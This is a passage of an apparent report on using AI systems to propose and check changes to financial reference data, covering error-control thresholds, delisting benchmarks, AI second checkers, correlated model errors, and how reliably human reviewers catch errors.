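Adding one allows for the possibility that the next accepted proposal is wrong. With 999 past proposals and a limit of 0.5%, the threshold may let through at most four wrong ones, because (4 + 1)/1,000 = 0.5%. The chance that the next proposal is both wrong and accepted is then at most 0.5%, on average over the samples the institution might have collected. This holds even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, although poor scores will lead to low coverage.

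The limit applies to all proposals, including those that go to a person. If the institution accepts only a quarter of them automatically, a 0.5% limit allows an error rate of 2% among those accepted. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, recommend limiting the total risk when an organisation has a fixed budget for errors, and limiting the average risk per accepted case when it wants to let only low-risk cases through.

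The original method cannot guarantee a limit on the error rate among accepted changes, because it requires that a stricter threshold never increases the measured loss. Suppose a system accepts 100 changes, two of them wrong. If a stricter threshold removes 50 correct changes and keeps both wrong ones, the error rate rises from 2% to 4%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to this case by allowing the error rate to exceed the limit by some margin. The margin is small if removing a single example from the data would barely change the chosen threshold.

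A related method, Learn Then Test, limits the accepted error rate with a stated level of confidence, such as 90%. Jin and colleagues combined it with a new confidence score based on how legible the text was, where it appeared on the page, and checks such as whether a second model agreed. With an error limit of 10%, their system could approve 49% to 72% of fields automatically, but that limit would be far too loose for bank account numbers.

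### When the data shift

These guarantees assume that past and future cases are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same mix and their order does not matter. An institution would break this assumption if it chose a threshold using London delisting notices and then applied it to Frankfurt ones. A new version of the model or a new notice format could break it too.

Zhou and Wang tested the effect on six groups of synthetic data that differed in how common errors were and how easy they were to detect. Some of the methods guaranteed that thresholds would exceed their error limit in no more than 10% of trials. With these methods, thresholds exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials when the past and new data both mixed all six groups, but in 9% to 30% of trials when Zhou and Wang chose thresholds on three groups and tested them on the other three.

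They found a similar problem in software that detects AI-generated images. One method exceeded its 20% error limit in every run where the new data included images from all three of the hardest generators, and in no run where it included images from one or none of them. A guarantee based on an average can therefore hide a high error rate in one group. For an asset manager, that group might be notices from a small exchange, which made up 2% of the past data.

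Choosing a threshold for each group and using the strictest one mostly solved the problem in the synthetic tests. But with a 10% error limit, coverage fell from 62% to 2%, partly because each group had few examples. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that guarantees for small groups have the same weakness. It also describes how to correct for a change in the mix of cases by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. If Frankfurt notices rise from 10% of the queue to 40%, the institution can give each past Frankfurt notice six times the weight of any other past notice. Reweighting does not help if the Frankfurt exchange changes its notices so that the model starts misreading them.

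Another response is to send unfamiliar cases to a person. Yu and colleagues added a check for days that differed from the training data and applied their model to ten other river stations, where the model was wrong 34% to 83% of the time. The check flagged every day at every station for human review. Reviewing every day had the lowest cost of the methods they compared at eight of the ten stations, but only with a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews. An asset manager that starts handling notices from a new exchange could similarly review every notice until it has enough known results to set a threshold.

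To keep thresholds up to date, the institution also needs to know the correct values for some of the changes it accepted automatically. If analysts check only low-confidence proposals, the institution will not learn whether high-confidence ones have become less reliable. Jin and colleagues suggest getting these values from the sample checks that financial institutions must already make on processed items, including automatically approved ones.

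### What zero errors in 300 checks can show

If an institution checks 300 randomly chosen changes and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance that 300 independent changes are all correct is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make finding no errors even less likely, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1%. Lonkar gives the exact limit for n checks without an error as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

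Whether 300 clean checks are enough to justify automatic acceptance depends on the field. They are just enough for the delisting dates in the earlier table, where review is no longer worth its cost once the error rate falls below 1%. For supplier bank accounts, the break-even error rate is about 0.06%, so the institution would need roughly 5,400 clean checks.

The checks also have to cover the field in question. If only ten of the 300 changes involved bank accounts, the error rate for bank accounts could be as high as 26%. Lonkar proves that any weighted average of quality scores can rank one system above another that does better on a critical field. For example, a system could read every company name correctly and still get most account numbers wrong.

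The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If all 300 notices follow one exchange's template, they may be weak evidence of how well the model reads other formats. Testing several fields at once also raises the chance that a lucky sample will make at least one field look more accurate than it is. To be 95% confident about five fields together, an institution can require 99% confidence for each. After 300 clean checks of each field, the upper limit on its error rate is then 1.5% instead of 1%.

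The person checking may also miss errors. If they notice only half of them, they could find none in 300 changes even with a true error rate of about 2%.

### Limited reviewer time

More changes may qualify for review under the rule than analysts have time to check. Yu and colleagues show that an institution with a fixed number of reviews should use them where the expected saving is largest, which may not be where the model is least certain. Reviewing a postcode with a 20% chance of being wrong has an expected saving of $1.20 with the figures used earlier, while reviewing a bank account number with a 0.5% chance of being wrong has an expected saving of $200. If some reviews take much longer than others, the institution should compare expected savings per minute of review.

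As a queue grows, each review also delays more cases. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes this delay in the cost of a reviewer's time. In its model, a reviewer should check an AI draft only if the draft's risk of error exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the loss from an error and the effectiveness of review. This threshold has the same form as c/(dL), except that the cost rises when the queue is busy.

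The threshold for review, meaning the chance of error above which a draft is worth checking, can rise just when errors become more common. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, a shift towards riskier drafts raised it from 10.6% to 32.9%. A market crash could raise the threshold for a security master by producing many unusual prices and corporate actions in the same week. Reviewers who check less when they are busy may therefore be using their time sensibly, though more errors will get through.

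Average waiting times also rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. In this model, if the work stays the same, they are proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the share of reviewers' time in use. Going from 80% to 90% use more than doubles the wait, and so does going from 90% to 95%. Errors that escape review add to the load if the same team has to correct them later.

Tired reviewers may also catch fewer errors. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, such as installing software or deleting files. Software gave each action a risk score and sent actions that scored above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. Turan assumed that the reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, and that the catch rate then fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

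| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions reviewed at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through at that threshold | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, more dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action than when the reviewer saw about two-thirds of the actions. Reviewing safe actions used up attention that the reviewer needed for dangerous ones. The shares of dangerous actions that got through are high partly because Turan chose difficult actions, which the software scored poorly.

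Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. If the catch rate stayed constant however many actions the reviewer saw, reviewing everything would let the fewest dangerous actions through. The simulation also has no breaks, shifts or second reviewers, any of which could restore the catch rate. An institution therefore cannot apply the simulation's best share to review to its security master. It could measure its own curve by planting wrong proposals at different points in an analyst's day and comparing how many the analyst catches early and late.

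## How accurately AI systems propose and check changes

To decide which changes need review, an institution must know how often its AI system is wrong. Tests published in 2026 suggest that models are good at finding out whether an event has happened and at copying values that a document states plainly. They are much less reliable when a source contains several plausible values, such as the dates in a delisting.

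### The event and its date

The test closest to maintaining a security master is DelistBench, which Yao and colleagues at the National University of Singapore released in August 2026. It has 1,200 records, each for one security on one exchange, and the model must determine what an institution should have recorded as of 31 December 2020. A third of the securities had a formally announced delisting by that date, a third had one announced later, and the rest were still listed in August 2026. The later delistings test whether a model that reads today's web pages wrongly records a delisting that had not yet been announced.

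Five models attempted every record twice, once from memory and once with web search. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with search did best.

| Measure | Best system | All five systems with search |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a delisting had been announced, all 1,200 records | 97.3% | 92.0–97.3% |
| Exact announcement date, 400 real delistings | 46.0% | 36.5–46.0% |
| Date within seven days, 400 real delistings | 58.2% | 46.5–58.2% |
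| Broad reason, 400 real delistings | 71.8% | 64.2–71.8% |
| Status, exact date and reason all right, 400 real delistings | 36.2% | 29.2–36.2% |

The 97.3% score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "no delisting" would be right on 800 of the 1,200 records, or 66.7%. That program would also score 66.7% on an overall measure that requires a correct "no" for records without a delisting, and the date (within seven days) and reason for records with one. The best system scored 81.5% on that measure, only about 15 points higher.

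Web search helped most with dates, raising the share within seven days of the correct date by 34 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. Even the best system missed about 7% of real delistings, which no approval checkpoint could catch.

Of the 3,750 wrong records from all the systems, 41% had only the date wrong and another 19% had both the date and the reason wrong. For example, a model gets the date wrong if it gives 20 April for Tarn Valley, because the London exchange announced the delisting on 9 March. Some of the records counted as wrong may be correct, because the benchmark's answer is the first qualifying disclosure that its makers found, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier one may exist.

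Accuracy also varied by country. With search, the five models on average found the delisting, the reason and the date to within seven days for 56% of delisted American companies, 40% of Canadian ones and 31% of British ones. An asset manager that tested a system mainly on American notices could therefore overestimate its accuracy on British ones.

An analyst who reviews a proposed delisting also needs usable evidence, and the systems often failed to supply it. Yao and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether the submitted web pages supported each answer. When a system reported a delisting, its evidence passed in 53% of cases and failed in 8%, and the checking model could not assess the other 39%. The most accurate system's evidence passed in only 41% of cases. Two human analysts rated 200 of these sets of evidence and agreed with the model on 78%. The analysts could assess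 more sets than the model could, so the true pass rate may be somewhat higher.

### Errors concentrated in real delistings

Yao and colleagues also tested which records an institution could accept without review. A statistical model estimated each record's risk of error from signals such as the system's stated confidence, the number of citations and the response time. They used 300 records to choose a risk threshold at which no more than 5% of accepted records were wrong, then applied it to 300 others. A record counted as right only if the status, exact date and reason were all correct. The best system's results on the new records were as follows.

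| Records | Number tested | Accepted automatically | Wrong among them | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real delistings | 95 | 18 | 8 | 44.4% |
| No delisting by the cutoff | 205 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 300 | 218 | 8 | 3.7% |

The overall error rate of 3.7% meets the 5% limit only because it includes 200 easy records. For those records, the system just confirmed that the security had not been delisted, which would require no change in a security master. Of the 18 accepted records that did need a change, eight were wrong. With so few records, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 69%, but even 22% is far too high for automatic updates.

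The other four systems had the same problem. Across all five, the published percentages imply 29 accepted errors, 28 of them on real delistings. One system, GPT-5.6 Luna, also exceeded the overall limit, because 6.8% of the records it accepted were wrong.

An institution can sort records by the system's answer, since it does not yet know which delistings really happened. It could accept low-risk "no" answers and send every reported delisting to an analyst, which is close to what Yao and colleagues recommend. The analyst could correct wrong dates and reasons. The institution would also need to check a sample of the "no" answers for missed delistings.

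### Review loads in production

In the test, 27.3% of records went to review, but that share depends on how many records are real delistings. The routing rule sent 77 of the 95 real delistings (81%) to a person and only five of the 205 other records (2.4%).

Suppose a security master has 10,000 listings and 1% of them are delisted during the period. At the test's rates, about 81 real delistings and 241 other records would go to review, or 3.2% of all records. The error rate among accepted answers would fall to about 0.09%, because about eight wrong delistings would be mixed in with more than 9,600 correct "no" answers. The system would be no better at identifying delistings than before, and 44% of the delistings it accepted would still be wrong.

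This estimate also relies heavily on the finding of no errors among the 200 accepted "no" records. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.5%, which would mean around 140 wrong records in the larger security master. Yao and colleagues advise institutions to set thresholds using a sample of their own records with the same mix of markets, languages and difficult cases as the full set. They would also require the system to find a minimum share of real delistings, since a system can reduce its review load by missing them.

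Analysts' time would cost much more than the model. Gemini 3.6 Flash with search cost about $118 for all 10,000 records, while the 322 reviews would cost about $1,600 at $5 each. A better but more expensive model could therefore be worthwhile if it removed even a tenth of the reviews.

### Adding evidence to a model's confidence

Jin and colleagues at OCBC found that models' stated confidence barely separated right values from wrong ones. The models extracted only 52% to 64% of fields correctly. With the accepted error rate limited to 10%, the models' own confidence signals allowed at most 7% of fields to be approved automatically, and usually far fewer.

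The combined score described earlier did much better. Software checked legibility and agreement between models, and compared each value's position with where that field usually appeared on similar documents. It also tested arithmetic, such as whether the net amount plus tax equalled the total.

The new score caught errors that resemble the date errors in DelistBench. In one case, a model mistook an invoice's print time for its issue date and stated 94% confidence, while the new score gave the date an 8% chance of being right. The score's AUROC was 0.91 or higher on every kind of document tested, far above that of the models' own signals.

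The share of fields that the full system could approve automatically depended on the error limit:

| Documents | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Advertising order forms | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |
| Synthetic invoices | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |

Both the 5% and 10% limits would be too high for most important reference data. A 5% limit allows 50 wrong values in every 1,000 accepted. With the invented costs used earlier, review is worthwhile unless the error rate is below 1% for a delisting date or about 0.06% for a supplier's bank account. Either limit would be acceptable for a postcode, because its break-even rate is 12.5%. For real invoices, tightening the limit from 10% to 5% cut the share of fields approved automatically from about half to just over a quarter, and a 1% limit would probably leave few.

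The method might work differently on reference data. Checking a value's position should help with settlement forms, which have a regular layout, but less with delisting notices written as ordinary prose. Check digits could be more useful than they were in the study, because its documents contained no ISINs or international bank account numbers. A form from a new counterparty would have no similar documents on file, so the system would tend to send its fields to a person.

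### How much output people still have to check

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much of a model's output a person must check to leave no more than 1% of items wrong. Four models did six document tasks common in regulated finance, including extracting 12 fields from a fund document and screening names against a list. Each model did the tasks in three ways: with a plain answer, with a citation and stated confidence for each item, and with a further step to check its own work. Ahuja chose the review threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

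| Set-up | Share to review | Tests in which the 1% limit held | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The 100% figure follows from the method, in which reviewers start with the items that have the lowest stated confidence and so have no basis for skipping any when confidence isn't stated. An institution could instead use the results for each task to decide what to review. All four models extracted the 12 fund fields without error in every set-up, so reviewers would have found nothing to correct in that output. The models were right only 80% of the time when reconciling balances with a list of transactions, and 89% of the time when classifying clients under EU rules.

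Self-checking added little to the set-up with citations and confidence alone. It saved about 50 more reviews per 1,000 items but took almost twice as long. Accuracy stayed at 94.8%, slightly below the 96.2% for plain answers, although the difference could be due to chance. Errors exceeded the limit in four tests of 20 with self-checking and in three without it, although Ahuja describes self-checking as the only set-up that failed to keep errors within the limit. The main benefit of self-checking was that the share of quoted passages that appeared in the source rose from 93% to 95%.

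These results probably overstate how well the models perform, since four of the six tasks used clean, computer-generated documents. The sample is also small. The average review share combines easy tasks with hard ones, so a data team would need that share for each of its own fields.

A model can quote a source accurately and still misinterpret it. In *From Prompt to Variable*, Gun (2026) used four model set-ups to extract economic shocks from American companies' annual reports and required a matching quotation for each one. Two AI judges rated only 25% to 44% of a sample of the records on current and past shocks as fully meeting the definition. Gun did not check the judges' ratings against human ratings, so the true share is uncertain.

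Gun also shows that more answers are usable when software accepts or rejects each part of a response separately. In one company's report, four of 32 quotations about risks failed the check because the quoted text ran across bullet points. The software then rejected the whole response, including valid answers about economic shocks. When Gun let each part pass or fail separately, the share of report sections for which all four set-ups gave usable answers on current and past shocks rose from 77.6% to 98.6%.

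A security master could likewise accept Tarn Valley's new status even if the quotation for the reason fails. But it should accept or hold back fields together when one is unsafe without the other. For example, if it accepted a share-merger ratio but held back the effective date, the accounting system might apply the ratio on the wrong day.

### AI as the second checker

A second AI system could check the first one's proposals before a person sees them. In *FinReporting*, the checking model sends doubtful fields to a person. It may also repair a value, but only if the original is missing or unreadable and the filing clearly supports the replacement. In a test with GPT-4o, now an old model, the full system was 90.2% accurate on American filings, compared with 89.4% for a simpler system. On Japanese filings, both were 88.4% accurate.

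A checking model can do much more if it consults the source. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with short briefs that gave nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as transposed digits or a figure for the wrong period. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up individual lines in the filings.

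For each of four limits on look-ups, Lijo gave the reviewer 25 briefs containing errors. The reviewer corrected none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every figure. A checker that sees only a well-formed proposal may therefore miss every error. If it also sees the exchange's notice, it could catch the error in Tarn Valley's announcement date.

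The reviewer's effort also depended on the error rate its instructions gave for the drafts. Under those instructions, an undetected error would waste ten hours and a look-up would take three minutes, so checking all nine figures saved time only if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. The reviewer usually checked nothing when told that 2% of briefs had an error, and it checked everything when told that 10% or more did.

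For one set of 40 briefs, Lijo then told the reviewer model that 3% contained an error, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up for 29 of the briefs, and nine of the 40 (22.5%) still had a wrong figure afterwards. When told the true rate, it corrected every error. Telling it to treat the 3% figure as unverified barely helped, as seven briefs still contained errors. In 26 of these 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

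An institution could avoid this problem by having software retrieve the source for every important field and by leaving the first model's track record out of the instructions. It should also test for naturally occurring errors, since Lijo tested one reviewing model on planted errors. Across the tests that allowed look-ups, the reviewer caught 89% of figures taken from another company in the brief, which left a visible duplicate, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error.

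AI agents may not use evidence of an error even when it is available to them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents on general tasks. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model classified the runs, and because the study included only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch mistakes. The findings still suggest giving the checker a specific comparison to make, such as "Does this date match the formal decision in the notice?", because a general request to look for problems may not be enough.

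### Errors that models share

Comparing two models' answers works best if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model gives a wrong date for 50 of 1,000 notices. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on an average of 2.5 notices, and the comparison will still catch some of those because the wrong dates will differ. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, 25 wrong dates will pass the comparison.

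Language models share some errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They agreed more often if both were accurate, came from the same developer or used the same basic architecture. Replacing two models with more accurate ones would therefore reduce the number of errors, but when both models were wrong, they might be more likely to give the same wrong answer.

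A checking model may repeat the proposing model's errors even if it is a different kind of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models for scoring work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even at high effort settings. People also disagree about how to score such work, so the overlap in errors may be smaller for facts such as an ISIN.

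*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that software looking for contradictions between answers cannot find a shared error if the wrong answers are consistent with each other. For instance, two models may both misread Tarn Valley's February warning as a delisting and agree on the status, date and reason. Checking the exchange's own list of current securities could expose the mistake because that list does not depend on either model's reading of the notice.

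Disagreement between models is still a useful reason to send a change for review. In the OCBC study, combining two models raised the share of fields that could be approved at the 5% limit by about two to seven percentage points over the better single-model system. The gain was modest because the other evidence had already identified most of the fields that could be approved.

### Pilots on corporate actions

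Chainlink's two pilots with financial institutions relied on agreement between models. Chainlink, which sells the technology, published the results. In the first pilot, described in *Transforming Asset Servicing With AI, Oracles, and Blockchains*, three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read European companies' announcements of dividends, share splits, interest payments and bond repayments. Euroclear, Swift and six financial institutions took part. The system accepted a record only if all three models' outputs matched.

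Chainlink reports that the models agreed on every bond event but differed on 7.2% of share events. That 7.2% was a single event, a Vodafone dividend announced in a 51-page earnings report, and the share announcements came from only ten issuers. The system correctly flagged the dividend for manual review. The models could have agreed on wrong answers for the other events, and the published results do not give a separate accuracy rate for each model.

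The second pilot, in 2025, involved 24 institutions, including ten market infrastructures such as DTCC, Swift and Euroclear, according to Ledger Insights' *DTCC, Swift, Euroclear in blockchain, AI Chainlink trials for corporate actions*. Chainlink reports that the models reached consensus on 100% of events, including some announced in Spanish and Chinese, but does not give the number of events. The second system could also accept a large majority rather than unanimity. The rise to 100% may reflect this looser rule, easier documents or better models.

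In the second pilot, the models also filled in ISINs that the announcements did not contain, and Chainlink reports that they were right in every test case. Relying on agreement between models is risky here, because no passage in the announcement can support the value and similar models may recall the same wrong code. Looking up the ISIN in an official database would be safer and would give reviewers evidence.

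The pilots covered easier cases. The first pilot used only mandatory events, mainly from large companies, and Chainlink left more complex events for a later phase. Dirk Löscher, head of custody and investor solutions at the securities depository Clearstream, told Asset Servicing Times that the source data is often complex, specific to one market and inconsistent in format. An offer from a small company with several options, each with its own deadline, would be a harder test than a large company's dividend.

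### Newer models and faulty answer keys

The newest of these results suggest that extracting plainly stated figures needs little review. In the October 2026 experiment, a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, drafted 140 briefs from filings published after its training and made no errors. With 95% confidence, its error rate is below about 2.1% per brief. Sonnet checked every line of 20 of the drafts and found nothing to correct. Lijo calculated that using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone.

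The delisting results may understate what the best models can do. Three of the five models in DelistBench were Flash or Flash-Lite versions, which are less capable than their developers' top models. A stronger model might choose the right date more often, but accuracy would have to rise well above 46% before an institution could accept the dates without review. Yao and colleagues published the answers along with the questions, so later models may have seen them in training. An institution would therefore learn more by testing models on a private set of recent notices.

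As models improve, mistakes in the tests matter more. Ahuja found that one answer key misclassified a client, so two models were marked wrong for giving the correct answer, while a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. The study's figures had passed every automatic check, and Ahuja found the error only after noticing an implausible result.

Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. *NumTrace* (2026) tests whether AI agents can trace the numbers in financial analysis to their sources. After its scoring software was revised during development, Claude's pass rate on one measure rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers had not changed. If an institution tests a system on 300 old notices and 2% of the institution's recorded dates are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make six errors. Analysts should therefore check every disagreement against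 the source before counting it as a model error.

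## How many errors human reviewers catch in experiments

No published experiment appears to have measured how many wrong AI proposals reference-data staff catch. Researchers have instead tested people who check typed data, spreadsheets, X-rays, drug doses and AI agents' answers. Where the number of errors was known, people working alone often missed between a quarter and a half of them.

These percentages depend on how hard the errors are to see, how common they are and who is checking, so they are not reliable estimates of an institution's own catch rate. Comparisons between checking methods probably apply more widely. If retyping values catches far more errors than looking at them when similar people check the same data, it is likely to catch far more in a security master too.

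### Checking typed data

*Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011) reports an experiment in which 195 students typed 30 paper data sheets into a computer. One group typed everything twice (double entry), a second typed once and then compared the screen with the paper by eye, and a third typed once without checking. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no checking.

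The participants made these errors themselves, so the experiment gives no catch rate. They were also checking their own work, which a maker-checker rule would forbid. *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) avoided the second problem by having 38 students each check 680 entries that someone else had entered, with errors planted among them.

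| Method | Students | Average errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the data again, with software flagging differences | 19 | 0.47 |
| Following on screen while someone reads the paper aloud | 7 | 1.14 |
| Comparing screen and paper by eye | 12 | 12.42 |

The gap between double entry and visual checking is too large to attribute to chance, but the read-aloud group was too small for a firm conclusion. Johnson and colleagues do not give the number of planted errors, so this experiment has no catch rate either. Even after visual checking, 98.2% of entries were correct, so a final record can be accurate despite poor checking.

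In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) gave 412 students 20 data sheets with planted errors. Double entry was again the most accurate method. But whenever its users left an error, they had made their two entries match each other instead of the paper sheet, sometimes by changing a correct value to a wrong one. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve the differences. Some clinical researchers already use a form of double entry, described in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, in which two people type the data independently and a third settles any disagreement.

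When an approval screen shows a proposed date next to the notice, the analyst checks it visually. With double entry, the analyst would instead read the Tarn Valley notice and type the announcement date before seeing the AI system's answer. Software would then compare the two dates. If the analyst typed 9 March and the system proposed 17 April, someone would have to go back to the notice, because changing one date to match the other would repeat the students' mistake.

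Double entry cannot catch an error that both readers make. Two readers seldom make the same typing slip, but a confusing notice can lead both the analyst and the model to the same wrong date.

### Inspecting spreadsheets

Spreadsheet experiments have measured catch rates, though their participants had to judge formulas as well as compare values. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 students to look for them, taking care to stop them from rushing. Working alone, the students caught 63% of the errors and overestimated how well they had done.

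In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors in a workbook of payroll, office expenses and projections, and recorded which cells each participant selected. Thirteen professionals, most of them accountants, corrected 72% of the errors, while 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58%.

| Type of error | Number planted | Professionals | Students |
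|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Clerical, such as spelling | 4 | 17% | 11% |

Most of the professionals thought the clerical errors were irrelevant. That may be reasonable in a budget, but an analyst who dismissed clerical errors in reference data could approve a misspelt legal name.

Experience did not help with every error. One formula compared spending with a limit of 7,000, although instructions on the sheet gave the limit as 70,000. 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula so easily that they did not look closely at the number. An analyst who has read hundreds of delisting notices might overlook a wrong date for the same reason.

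Reviewers who notice an error may still fail to fix it. When another formula referred to the wrong cell, 38% of the professionals repaired it, and a further 46% noticed a problem but entered a new formula that was also wrong. A test of an approval checkpoint should therefore compare the value that reaches the approved record with the source, as well as count the proposals that analysts stopped.

The advantage of professionals varies across studies. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007), a review of the field, describes a 1993 experiment in which participants caught 56% of the errors on average. Accountants caught only slightly more errors than business students, and experienced spreadsheet users did no better than inexperienced ones.

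Plausible errors are harder to catch. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that proofreaders find about 85% to 95% of misspellings that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce a different real word, such as "love" for "live". A language model's errors tend to resemble the real-word misspellings. For Tarn Valley, 17 April is a real date from a genuine notice, but it isn't the announcement date.

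### Rare errors

Bishop and McDaid's participants had 42 errors to find in one workbook. If an AI system's proposals are wrong 1% of the time, an analyst would have to review about 4,200 of them to encounter that many errors. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Breast screening provides strong evidence that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The difficulty of the cases cannot explain the difference, since both groups read the same ones. In an earlier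 laboratory study, *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect could be smaller for reference data than for image searches, because an analyst checking a date usually knows what to compare and roughly where to find it. But an analyst who expects the proposal to be right may stop at the first matching date in the notice, much as a radiologist may end a search too soon.

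Some reduction in checking is sensible when errors are rare. Lijo models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of missing an error. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, while a missed one costs 600 minutes. In this model, the lowest-cost catch rate depends on how many drafts are wrong:

| Share of drafts with an error | Lowest-cost catch rate | Share of drafts with a missed error |
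|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |

A better AI system therefore saves this reviewer time but does not make the record more accurate until errors are too rare to be worth checking for. A falling catch rate does not always mean that reviewers are careless, so an institution should also consider how many errors get through.

The reviewer has to know the error rate for this to work. If more than 8.5% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes the rate is a tenth of its true value, the reviewer spends about 12 fewer minutes on each draft. But the organisation loses 33.5 extra minutes per draft once someone has dealt with the missed errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only seven minutes. When analysts are unsure how accurate a new model is, being too suspicious therefore wastes less time than being too trusting.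 The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, but too much trust leads to less checking and more missed errors under other assumptions as well.

### Attention over time

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours. The pointer moved in equal steps but occasionally jumped twice as far, and the volunteers had to press a key when it did. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. The miss rate changed little after that.

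This task is more like watching a screen for alerts than working through a queue, because the volunteers could not set their own pace or go back to check. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) found a more reassuring result in a much larger trial of skilled readers in England's breast screening programme, where two people read each woman's X-rays. For half the batches, the second person read the cases in reverse order. If attention fell towards the end of a batch, reversing the order should have found more cancers, because each reader would have been fresh for the cases the other read when tired. Across nearly 1.2 million women, the detection rate was 0.88% with the order reversed and 0.87% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

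The median batch had 35 cases, so the trial does not rule out a decline over a day of several hundred data changes. But it is evidence against assuming that every reviewer tires at the same rate, or that Mackworth's results apply to any repetitive job. Turan's simulation uses a fatigue curve in which the catch rate falls with each further review, but this remains an assumption for reference-data staff.

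### Automation bias

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to approving reference data. The researchers recruited 2,784 American crowdworkers to find greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports. Each person reviewed ten suggestions attributed to AI. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right, whether people had to correct the errors they flagged, and whether they earned a bonus for accuracy.

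People who had to supply corrections were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. Many approval screens similarly let an analyst approve a change with one click but require a typed reason and a new value to reject it. Letting the analyst flag a doubtful value with one click and correct it later, or pass it to a colleague, would reduce this difference in effort.

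Participants' attitudes to AI, reported a week earlier, predicted their performance better than age, sex or other demographic details did. Sceptical people caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation relied on the suggestions too much. Because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, making an analyst more sceptical might not have the same effect. The participants were also members of the public with no professional responsibility for the figures.

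Professionals accept wrong suggestions too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had received 20 hours of training on AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others.

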